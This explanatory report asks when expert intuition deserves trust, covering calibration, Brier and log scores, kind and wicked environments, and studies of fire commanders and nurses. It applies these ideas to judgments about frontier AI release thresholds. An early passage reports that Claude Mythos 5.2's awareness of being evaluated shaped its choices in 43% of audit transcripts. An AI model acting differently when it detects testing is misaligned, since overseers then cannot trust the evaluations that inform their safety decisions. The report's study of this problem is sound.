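# When expert intuition can be trusted, and whether frontier AI risk meets the conditions

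## The question and the terms it uses

Expert intuition is a judgment that an experienced person makes quickly, without conscious reasoning or awareness of the cues behind it. Psychologists have argued for decades about how far to trust it. The argument now matters in artificial intelligence because someone has to decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release, and tests often don't settle the question.

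The decisions here concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some developers have published capability thresholds for these models, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will require stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two for chemical and biological weapons. It explained them in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document in which it reports the model's tests and its own safety judgments. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the upper one if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 between the two, "with some uncertainty". In June, it had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 and called it "a much less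 clear judgment than for previous models".

The results for the next model, Mythos 5.2, show why such judgments are hard. Anthropic had people work with the model on a research scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. These results don't settle whether the model could replace a rare expert. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model fell short of the upper threshold, but asked what higher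 number would have crossed it. Mowshowitz described such marginal decisions as ultimately "a function of vibes", but granted that most of them turn out well.

More testing does not automatically fix this, partly because models can tell when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that this awareness shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. Where tests can't settle a question, expert intuition carries weight. What would make that intuition trustworthy?

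Researchers call an outcome catastrophic if AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or comparable harm. Surveys vary in how they define the term, so a probability from one of them means little without its definition. Some experts feel strongly that such an outcome is likely, and others feel just as strongly that the idea is far-fetched. Both views are intuitions, and this report holds them to the same standard, even if one is more comfortable or more cautious.

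### Knowing a lot, feeling sure and being right

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who expected to disagree, wrote the standard treatment of expert intuition, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating flaws in intuitive judgment, while Klein had spent much of his studying people whose snap judgments were very good, such as fire commanders. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn and the person has had a proper chance to learn it. They also concluded that asking experts how sure they are is not a useful way to decide whether to trust their intuitions.

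The word "expertise" is used for three different things: how much a person knows, how sure the person feels, and how often the person is right. A person can have one without the others. For example, a financial analyst may know a company thoroughly and be good at judging whether its products will sell. Kahneman and Klein point out that this skill does not extend to judging whether the company's shares are underpriced, because the market price already reflects what analysts can find out.

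People can just as easily be confident in judgments that are inaccurate. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed and tested candidates for officer training, and each time felt strongly that he knew how the candidate would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He named this the illusion of validity. Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, whatever its quality, so weak evidence that all points one way can leave a person very sure. They also found that mistaken intuitions feel the same as correct ones, with "no subjective marker" to separate them.

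Researchers who build frontier AI models know things about them that almost nobody else does, but this is different from being able to predict what the models will do to the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares AI researchers, who have the subject knowledge, with superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. The study found no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group on the question of when AI will match human abilities across the board.

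### How to grade a forecaster

Being right is hard to define when forecasts are probabilities. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it does not happen, that one case is not enough to judge whether the person was wrong. With a hundred such forecasts, we can check whether about 90 of the events happened.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a forecaster gives each of 100 predictions a 90% chance, about 90 should come true. A forecaster is overconfident when they are surer than the accuracy of their judgments warrants. If only 70 of those predictions come true, the forecaster is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

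Suppose a second forecaster knows that about 70% of events of this kind happen, and says 70% every time. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they are useless to anyone who needs to know *which* of the hundred events to prepare for, because they are all the same. The forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A third forecaster gives 85% to 80 of the events, of which 68 happen, and 10% to the other 20, of which two happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has some discrimination, so a reader can learn from the forecasts which events are more likely.

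A scoring rule is a formula that grades probability forecasts against outcomes. The best known comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For a single yes/no forecast, the modern version of the Brier score is

(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Say 90% and see the event happen, and the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Say 90% and see it fail to happen, and the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its scores are twice as large.) Averaged over the hundred events, the three forecasters come out like this:

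| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% every time | 0.25 |
| Base rate only | 70% every time | 0.21 |
| Calibrated, with discrimination | 85% for 80 events, 10% for 20 | 0.12 |

A person who shrugged and said 50% every time would also score 0.25, so the overconfident forecaster has done no better than a coin.

Brier worried that forecasters would announce whatever scored well instead of what they believed. Squared error removes this incentive. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by announcing what they believe. Statisticians call rules with this property proper, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and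 Raftery, 2005) sets out the general theory. The absolute distance between p and x looks like a sensible score but isn't proper, because someone who believed the chance was 70% would do best by announcing 100%.

Real forecasters can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain below 20%, it rained about 7% of the time, and when they put it at 80% or more, it rained half the time. They could tell wet days from dry ones, but their probabilities needed adjusting. Anyone with this record can make the adjustment by reading "80% or more" as "about even". If a forecaster gives the same probability every day, adjusting it won't help distinguish wet days from dry ones.

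A forecast can be correct without showing skill. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of meteorologists, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always correct and almost worthless. Judgments about danger can have the same problem. Someone who has said of every AI model so far that it will not cause a catastrophe has a perfect record, but could have achieved it without looking at the models. Someone who calls every new model a grave danger has also shown no ability to discriminate between dangerous and safe models.

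The logarithmic score penalizes extreme claims that turn out wrong more heavily than the Brier score does. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so higher is better and zero is perfect. If an event occurs after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the score (using natural logarithms) is about −4.6. At 0.1% it is about −6.9. At 0% it is minus infinity, and the forecaster's average stays there however good the later forecasts are. The Brier scores for the same three mistakes are 0.98, 0.998 and 1, which hardly differ. The choice of rule is therefore important for forecasts of disasters, where the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance can matter a great deal. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) lists Good Judgment Open as using the Brier score and Metaculus as using the logarithmic score.

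Judging a forecaster's track record or calibration requires known outcomes. Sarma and colleagues treat artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, as a one-time event that had not yet occurred, so nobody had a track record of predicting it. They add that a forecaster with good calibration on short, precise questions, such as whether a model will pass a particular test by a particular date, may have poor calibration on long, vague ones. The lack of outcomes is a greater problem for forecasts of catastrophe, because the event that would test them is one everyone hopes to avoid.

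### Trusting a person and assessing an argument

So far the question has been whether to take someone's word. Often there is no need to, because the person has given reasons.

Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle that shows the difference between checking an answer and trusting the person who gives it. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Nearly everyone immediately thinks the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the answer must be 5 cents. Anyone can follow that check, no matter who offers it or how often that person has been wrong before. The same difference appears in chess when an expert's intuition is right. A great player sees a move that other grandmasters miss. At first the others have only the player's reputation to go on, but they can recognize that the move works once somebody leads them through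 it.

An intuition's credibility has to come from the person who has it, either from their record or, failing that, from evidence that they had a real chance to learn the skill. An explicit argument or model can be credible whoever makes it, because other people can examine the premises and check whether the conclusion follows. If nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophe, that is a good reason to discount an expert's gut feeling, and equally so whether the feeling is that catastrophe is coming or that it is not. The lack of a track record does not refute an argument for either conclusion, because someone who rejects an argument has to find the faulty step in it.

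AI companies sometimes give reasons that outsiders can examine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks its case about misaligned models (models with aims their developers did not intend) into eight numbered claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", partly because of experience with earlier models. Among the limitations, the company lists the possibility that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. A reader outside the field can compare these statements and ask how far experience with earlier models supports the claim if the next one might be different in kind. A stated number also helps, because outsiders can ask how it was measured, which they cannot usefully ask about a feeling. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures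 did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

Arguments, like intuitions, can be unreliable. A long argument can be wrong at any step, and a coherent story tends to make people too confident. People can inspect an argument for errors, but this helps only if someone does it. Sarma and colleagues complain that influential models of AI timelines usually come from one team or one person, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them or vary their assumptions. Some of those models depend on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, and the estimates span orders of magnitude.

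An input like that is often someone's best guess, so a single piece of reasoning can contain both argument and intuition. The arithmetic may be correct while the number fed into it is a hunch. Readers can check the arithmetic themselves, but to judge the hunch they have to ask what reason there is to trust the person who had it.

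## The theory: when experience produces skill

Kahneman and Klein begin by asking what happens when a fire commander senses that a house is about to collapse. They derive their conditions for trusting an expert's hunch from the answer, because a hunch can only be as good as the process that produced it.

### Two research traditions

Klein belongs to a tradition called naturalistic decision making, which studies experienced people doing their ordinary work. It grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that grandmasters quickly spotted the most promising moves, while mediocre players often didn't consider them. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. The fire commanders Klein studied worked in much the same way. They usually thought of a single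 plan, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if it seemed likely to work.

Researchers in Kahneman's tradition, known as heuristics and biases, look for the mistakes that mental shortcuts produce. In the tradition's first study, in 1969, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked statisticians and research methodologists how many subjects an experiment needed. The participants, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, relied on intuition, ignored rules they certainly knew and chose badly.

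These findings don't contradict each other, partly because the researchers studied different people. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, pointed out that the skeptics had mostly examined experts on human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while the admirers had mostly examined experts in stable subjects such as physics. The two traditions also use different standards. Klein's colleagues compare a professional with the best people in the same job, while Kahneman's compare the professional with a formula that makes the best possible use of the same information. A clinician who beats every novice but loses to the formula would be a success by the first standard and a failure by the second.

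### Intuition as recognition

Both men accept Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. A nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as anyone who notices that a friend looks tired. The nurse may be unable to say what the cue was, just as a small child can't explain how to tell a dog from a cat.

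Chess provides good evidence for this account. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), a review of the research, describes an experiment in which Chase and Simon briefly showed people a chessboard and asked them to recall it. Masters did much better than novices when the position came from a real game, but no better when the pieces were placed at random. A generally superior memory would have helped with both boards, so the masters must have been recognizing familiar arrangements.

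If intuition is recognition, it can be skilled only under two conditions. First, the situation must provide cues that have a stable relationship to what happens next. Kahneman and Klein call this the validity of the environment. Second, the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, which takes prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

People still have intuitions when these conditions aren't met. Suppose someone asks you to guess the college grades of Julie, a graduating senior who could read fluently at age four. Most people immediately think of a grade average about as impressive as her early reading. They have answered an easier question, how precocious she was, and converted the answer into a grade average, even though early reading predicts college grades only weakly. Kahneman and Klein accept that such shortcuts are often useful.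 But an answer produced by substitution can come to mind just as quickly as one produced by recognition.

This is why confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Experts can be very good at noticing when a situation breaks a familiar pattern, but they don't seem to be as good at working out where their own judgments came from.

### Uncertain is different from unpredictable

An environment can have high validity even when individual outcomes are hard to predict. Poker is the standard example. A bet at even odds that wins 55% of the time will still often lose, but a player who learns through practice to recognize such bets will come out ahead over many hands. Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same category.

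In a zero-validity environment, no available cue helps predict the outcome. Kahneman and Klein's examples are the future prices of individual stocks and long-range political events. Stock prices are hard to predict because they already reflect what people can find out. For politics, Kahneman and Klein ask what would have happened if the three fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The 20th century would have been very different, but nobody could have known how. People who forecast in such environments will sometimes be right by luck, and a run of luck can convince them that they have a skill.

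Most professional work falls between poker and stock picking in validity. Klein told McKinsey Quarterly that most corporate decisions don't have high validity but are far above the low-validity situations that worry him and Kahneman, so an executive's intuition usually contains some information. Kahneman was warier, especially about problems that are unique or nearly so. The theory can't settle this disagreement because it has no threshold for how much validity is enough.

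### Experts with gaps in their skill

Auditors can be good at assessing hard data, such as the money a company's customers owe it, and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning real skill at some of a profession's tasks and little or none at others. They think it is typical of professionals.

Experts can be skilled at one task and unskilled at another that is very similar. Financial analysts can assess a company well without being able to tell whether its shares are a bargain. Larrick and Feiler explain that valuing a stock is fairly easy, because a simple rule based on the ratio of price to earnings in the wider market gives roughly the right value, and analysts tend to agree. Predicting how the price will *change* is close to impossible, even though the analyst, the company and the data are the same.

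According to Kahneman, experts don't notice where their skill ends because they get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks, much of it encouraging, but learn of their long-term failures late, rarely and from ambiguous evidence. They become confident on the tasks they have learned and carry that confidence over to tasks they haven't. The experts Klein studies seem less prone to this. Weather forecasters and structural engineers often refuse to give opinions outside their specialty, perhaps because their professions have standard methods and clear consequences for error.

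The theory therefore applies to individual tasks, and it is too crude to ask whether a whole profession has good intuition. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, cite Kahneman and Klein to justify using panels of experts to grade AI models, and name intelligence analysis among the fields where important tasks may meet the conditions. Shanteau had listed intelligence analysts among the professionals who perform poorly. Both could be right about different tasks, but then someone has to specify which tasks meet the conditions. Goldfarb and colleagues found that experts grading AI news reporting applied a set of standards consistently, and that an automated judge could match them. This doesn't show that the experts' grades were correct, because experts can agree with one another and all be wrong.

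Even a highly skilled person in a regular field can face a situation that practice never covered. Kahneman and Klein's example is a crew of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports has suffered unexpected damage. The building still obeys the laws of physics, and there may well be signs that it is about to fall, but the crew has had no chance to learn them. Klein stresses that real experts are often good at noticing that a case is strange, like a physician who realizes that the symptoms fit no familiar disease and starts a deliberate search. This skill is valuable because experts can then stop relying on the old patterns, but it doesn't give them a new one to use.

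### Kind and wicked environments

Early in the 20th century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He made his forecasts by feeling patients' tongues, which he believed showed signs of the disease, and he was invariably right. Because he didn't wash his hands, he was spreading typhoid from patient to patient, and each new case seemed to confirm his method.

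The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and it connects outcomes to the judgments responsible for them. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story and offers a more exact account.

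Clear feedback doesn't guarantee skill. The physician predicted typhoid and the patient came down with it, so more feedback of the same sort would only have made him surer. Popular versions of the theory tend to reduce it to clear rules and quick feedback. *Kind and Wicked* (2024), a short blog post, gives board games as an example of a kind environment, and includes computer science because programming languages have well-defined syntax and compilers point out errors immediately.

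Hogarth and colleagues compare the learning setting (L), where a person picks up a lesson, with the target setting (T), where the person applies it. This comparison replaces the question about feedback. The environment is kind if what the person saw in L matches what they will face in T, and wicked if the two differ systematically. Hogarth and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with a manager who uses a test to choose job applicants and learns from how past hires turned out.

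| Relation between L and T | What happens to the manager | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Test scores predict job performance perfectly | Kind |
| Same apart from random error | Scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| L is missing part of T | The manager never sees how low scorers would have done, because they weren't hired | Wicked |
| T is missing part of L | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager doesn't know | Wicked |
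| L and T overlap only partly | New hires get special help, such as excellent mentors, which makes the test look better than it is | Wicked |
| Nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance | Wicked |

When the mismatch is random, the manager will often be wrong, perhaps more often than in some of the wicked cases, but a larger sample brings the estimate closer to the truth. When the mismatch is systematic, a larger sample may just repeat the mistake. People also tend to assume that the settings match unless something prompts them to ask. Even if they realize that information is missing, they often can't tell how to correct for it.

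The definition of a kind environment no longer includes speed or clear rules. A compiler's error messages are excellent training for writing code that compiles but poor training for judging whether the code will withstand an attack, because attackers do things that the programmer's own tests never did. A changing environment can still be kind if past experience shows how it changes, as with the seasons.

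In this model, kindness and validity are also separate properties. A fair coin is kind by this definition, since past tosses are a representative sample of future ones, but it has no validity. People who watch many tosses correctly learn that nobody can predict them. Skilled intuition requires both cues that predict outcomes and experience that represents those cues fairly.

The damaged skyscraper fits the row in which L is missing part of T. So does a case in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* by Brooker, who builds large computer systems at Amazon Web Services. After the Chernobyl disaster, Anatoly Dyatlov, who had supervised the fatal test, asked how the operators should have compensated for design errors they didn't know about. Brooker takes this to mean that operators could have applied everything they had learned correctly and still have misjudged the reactor. Brooker adds that large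 systems have so many possible states that nobody can have seen them all.

### Which tasks reward experience

Shanteau came at the same problem by comparing occupations. Experience seemed to produce real competence in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, among others. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges and personnel selectors did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Shanteau then looked for features of the work that separated the good performers from the bad ones:

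| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do poorly |
|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays the same | It changes while they judge it |
| They judge objects | They judge behavior |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree |
| Problems are fairly predictable | Problems are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Tasks repeat | Each task is unique |
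| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| Problems break into parts | Problems don't break into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Shanteau's list included predictability, repetition and feedback 17 years before Kahneman and Klein. The list is less useful for explaining expertise, because some of the features may result from it. As members of a profession come to understand their subject, they develop decision aids and ways to break problems down, which can move the profession from the right-hand column to the left. Shanteau also treated the task as only one of five ingredients of competence, along with knowledge of the field, suitable psychological traits, the cognitive skills to make tough decisions, and good decision strategies.

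### Is the theory circular?

Kahneman and Klein say that experts fail where validity is low, but part of their evidence that validity is low in politics is that experts failed there. The experts Philip Tetlock studied made long-range political forecasts that were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. If expert failure always proves that validity is low, no result could count against the theory.

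The way out is to measure the environment separately from the expert. Psychologists have a standard tool for this, the lens model, named after the idea that people see the world through a set of imperfect cues. Leaving out a term for patterns that simple weighted formulas miss, its central equation is

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Accuracy here is the correlation between a person's judgments and the outcomes. Rₑ is how well the best weighted formula can predict the outcomes from the available cues. Rₛ is how consistently the person uses the cues, and G is how closely the person's weighting of them matches the best one. Suppose two experts both have an accuracy of 0.4. The first weights the cues perfectly and uses them with perfect consistency, but Rₑ is only 0.4. The second works where the cues predict the outcome perfectly (Rₑ = 1), but has a G of 0.5 and an Rₛ of 0.8. We can't tell from accuracy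 alone that the first expert has reached the limit of the available cues, while the second could do much better.

Calculating Rₑ requires many similar cases with known outcomes, and Rₑ only covers the cues researchers thought to include. Where such cases don't exist, people have to assess validity by reasoning about causes, as Kahneman and Klein do with share prices and burning buildings. That reasoning can be good, but it deserves the same scrutiny as any other argument.

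Some experts have also failed even though valid cues existed. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed, but Kahneman and Klein report that they gave too much weight to things like a player's appearance. Larrick and Feiler note that teams also overvalued speed compared with patience and power at bat, until statistical analysis changed their minds. The environment was regular enough for statisticians to find a pattern that the scouts had missed.

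Soil judges are an even more awkward case. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, describes a study where expert judges relied on irrelevant materials when classifying soil samples. They should have been able to correct themselves, because laboratory analysis of soil is objective and fairly easy to get. Bolger suggests that the test may have been unfair, since the "irrelevant" materials could matter in other tasks that soil judges often do. If so, relying on them was a reasonable habit that happened to count against the judges in this test.

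The theory isn't circular, but people can easily use it in a circular way. It takes further evidence to tell whether an expert's failure came from an unpredictable environment, from bad learning in a predictable one, or from a test that missed what the expert is good at.

### Are the conditions really necessary?

Kahneman and Klein say that skilled intuition requires an opportunity to learn valid cues. Without one, they write, an accurate intuition can only be a lucky accident or magic. This is a claim about skill, so someone who hasn't had that opportunity may still be right, but their intuition gives us no reason to think they are right or wrong.

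Hogarth and colleagues go further and say that intuitions from wicked environments are likely to be mistaken. That seems right when experience misleads people in a particular direction, as it did the typhoid physician. It seems too strong when feedback is merely absent, because an intuition can be unsupported without being likely to be wrong.

Some validity is necessary, because nobody can learn a pattern that isn't there. Beyond that minimum, validity is a matter of degree. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled about five decades of lens-model studies; the 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. It found that people can reach similar levels of cognitive performance in noisy and predictable environments. Noise lowers the maximum accuracy, but people can still make decent use of the cues they have. In noisy environments a formula will usually do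 better still, largely because it applies weak cues more consistently than people do.

Knowledge from other people can partly replace feedback from one's own experience. Medical students don't have to discover each treatment by trial and error, because they start with what thousands of earlier studies found. Larrick and Feiler call this collective learning. Another of their examples is poisonous mushrooms, which we can learn about from feedback that other people received. Students still need practice to turn such knowledge into quick, reliable judgment. In their review of learning studies, Karelaia and Hogarth found that the most effective feedback was information about the task itself. Telling people how the cues relate to the outcome can therefore reduce the experience they need by a lot.

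Speed of feedback is probably the most flexible of the conditions. Life insurance underwriters often wait years to learn whether a decision was sound, and Bolger lists this delay as an obstacle to expertise. By then they may have forgotten their reasons. Writing these down at the time would help, although it can't give them more rounds of practice in a career.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee skill either. *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014), a meta-analysis, found that practice designed to improve performance explained 26% of the differences between people in games, 21% in music and 18% in sports, but less than 1% in professions. Critics say the analysis defined deliberate practice differently from the researchers who coined the term. The low figure for professions doesn't mean that novices would do as well as professionals,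 because it describes only differences among the people studied. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat years on the job as evidence of skill.

### Can practice on one task carry over to another?

Skill mostly doesn't seem to transfer easily, even between similar tasks. If so, the practice condition is much more demanding, because experts who have never faced a particular problem often have long experience only with something similar. *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (Kilov, 2020) collects the evidence. Air-traffic controllers, whose job is to keep track of many things at once, did no better than other people at keeping track of shapes and colors. Professional baseball hitters couldn't hit the softball champion Jenny Finch's pitches, though the pitches were slower and the ball was bigger than they were used to. Highly skilled Tetris players were better than others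 at mentally rotating Tetris shapes, but not other shapes.

Experience can even become a handicap when the rules change. When researchers altered the game of bridge, experts' play suffered more than novices', and expert accountants were slower than novices to adapt to a tax law that made an old rule obsolete. Kilov cautions that some of the changes were arbitrary and that some skills, such as reading, carry over widely.

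Simulators are a more promising route, but the results are mixed. In one of Kilov's examples, surgeons' years of practice did not correlate with their performance on a virtual-reality version of keyhole surgery. In another study, performance on training simulators predicted performance in the clinic poorly. Yet flight simulators let pilots practice for emergencies that would be deadly to learn about in the air. Hogarth and Soyer let participants watch a simulated process produce one outcome after another, and their estimates became quite accurate on probability problems that people usually get wrong.

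These cases differ in how closely the practice matches the real task. Hogarth and Soyer's simulation worked because they knew the process exactly and could reproduce it. Aircraft designers likewise know a great deal about how planes behave. If people build a simulator before they understand what they are simulating, its users will learn intuitions about the simulator, and those will feel just as convincing as accurate ones.

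### Messy is different from wicked

Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* distinguishes wicked domains from ill-structured ones, which people often confuse. A domain is ill-structured when cases that go by the same name vary a great deal. Two heart attacks may look quite different, as may two companies' competitive advantages, whereas a quadratic equation works the same way every time. Whether a domain is wicked depends on what a person can learn from its cases.

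Medicine has plenty of valid cues, but emergency physicians often send patients home or to another ward and never find out what happened to them. If the hospital forwarded the outcomes, the physicians would have a much kinder learning environment, even though their patients would be just as varied. An experiment reported in *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* suggests that people can develop skill at messy problems. Given a moderately ill-structured problem, experts chose fewer but more informative facts than novices did and made more accurate judgments.

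Commoncog concludes that people can build kinder learning environments in any domain, however ill-structured or wicked. But skill also requires regularities to learn, which better feedback can reveal but not create. An investor who writes down every prediction and checks it later will get much better feedback, but if nothing predicts the price, the records will only show this more clearly.

### A checklist for a particular judgment

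Hogarth proposed that people question their intuitions by asking how often they have made that kind of judgment, what feedback they received, whether their actions affected the outcome, and how much luck mattered. Combined with Kahneman and Klein's conditions, these questions reduce to five conditions. They apply to one kind of judgment at a time, and whether each is met will usually be a matter of degree. The last condition is the hardest for experts to check from their own experience, because that experience doesn't include the outcomes they never saw.

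| Condition | What to ask | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Regular cues | Do signs that the expert can observe have a stable relationship to the outcome? | Changes in the price of a stock |
| Practice | Has the expert made this same kind of judgment many times? | Firefighters in the damaged skyscraper |
| Speed of feedback | Does the expert learn the outcome soon enough to connect it to the judgment? | Life insurance underwriting |
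| Clarity of feedback | Is it obvious whether the judgment was right? | A psychological diagnosis that nobody can confirm |
| Representative outcomes | Are the outcomes the expert has seen a fair sample of those the judgment is about? | The physician who spread typhoid |

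## Studies of professionals outside AI

In 1984 the US Army asked for research on how people make life-and-death decisions under extreme time pressure. Some people plainly decided well in less than half an hour, although according to the literature nobody could, so Klein's small research company proposed to interview firefighters. Klein (2011), in *Insight*, recalls trying out the questions on an officer who had been in command for 12 years. The officer couldn't think of any decision he had ever made. He said that he just followed the procedures, and that nobody had written them down.

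### Fire commanders

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. The officers described 32 incidents, most of them difficult or unusual. The researchers drew up a timeline of each incident and marked every point where the officer could have done something else, even if no alternative had crossed the officer's mind. There were 156 of these decision points. At 18 of them the officer consciously compared options, and at 11 the situation was so unfamiliar that the officer had to invent a response. At the other 127, the officer recognized a familiar kind of situation and did what it called for. Officers made 78% of the decisions in under a minute.

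The researchers had expected commanders to compare at least two plans. They also pressed each commander for signs of having weighed options, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none. Their findings are therefore unlikely to simply reflect what they hoped to find.

One of Klein's examples shows how an expert can make a choice without noticing it. A commander saw smoke coming from the back of a house, guessed that the kitchen was on fire, and sent a crew in through the front with a hose. Klein asked why the crew hadn't stayed outside, broken a back window and sprayed from there. The commander replied that this would have pushed the fire further into the house. He knew why the alternative was worse, but he hadn't thought of it at the time.

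Klein and colleagues call this process recognition-primed decision making. The commander recognizes what kind of fire it is, which brings to mind a sensible goal, the cues to watch, what to expect next, and a usual response. The commander then imagines carrying out that response. If it works, the commander gives the order. If it doesn't, the commander adjusts the plan, or drops it and imagines another. The commander considers only one plan at a time.

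In one rescue, a woman had jumped from a highway overpass and landed on the metal supports of a road sign. She lay there face down and barely conscious while two firefighters held on to her. The standard harness fastens at the front, and the commander pictured turning her over to attach it and saw that this would be dangerous. He then pictured fastening it from behind and saw that it would strain her back. A second standard device had the same problems. He then thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders and which is easy to attach from behind. He considered all three and chose the belt in less than a minute.

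Ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman was slender, so she slipped through the belt and fell. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realized afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists instead. He had imagined each plan carefully, but he could only avoid the problems he thought of.

In the best-known case from these interviews, a lieutenant led a crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The lieutenant credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the quiet and the weak effect of the water didn't fit the pattern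 of fires he knew. He didn't sense the hidden fire or foresee the collapse. A mismatch of this kind prompted a new plan at three of the 156 decision points.

Recognition was less useful when a fire at an oil pumping station burned for almost a week. The local officers had never dealt with anything like it. They relied on recognition at 10 of the 22 decision points in that fire, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. They spent hours discussing many of the remaining decisions in groups and eventually brought in consultants. This fits Kahneman and Klein's theory well. The officers also seem to have noticed that their experience did not cover the situation.

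Klein and colleagues studied how fire commanders made decisions, whether or not the decisions were correct, so their findings don't show how often commanders are right. They did come across some errors of judgment. The officers were recalling memorable incidents, sometimes more than five years later, and the researchers had no formal check on whether two people would classify the same decision in the same way. A commander who had learned bad patterns would fit the model just as well, acting quickly on the first plan that came to mind and feeling no need to consider another.

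### Neonatal nurses

Nurses in neonatal intensive care provide somewhat stronger evidence. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study in which Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it, but when asked about particular cases, they described a range of cues. Some were not yet in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers turned into a training program. Educators still use this interview method to design lessons on recognizing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as in *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026).

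A blood test is a better check on intuition than a firefighter's recollection, because its result doesn't depend on what the nurse thought. The nurses also can't have learned the unpublished cues from a textbook. But to know how accurate their hunches were, we would need to know how often they suspected an infection that wasn't there.

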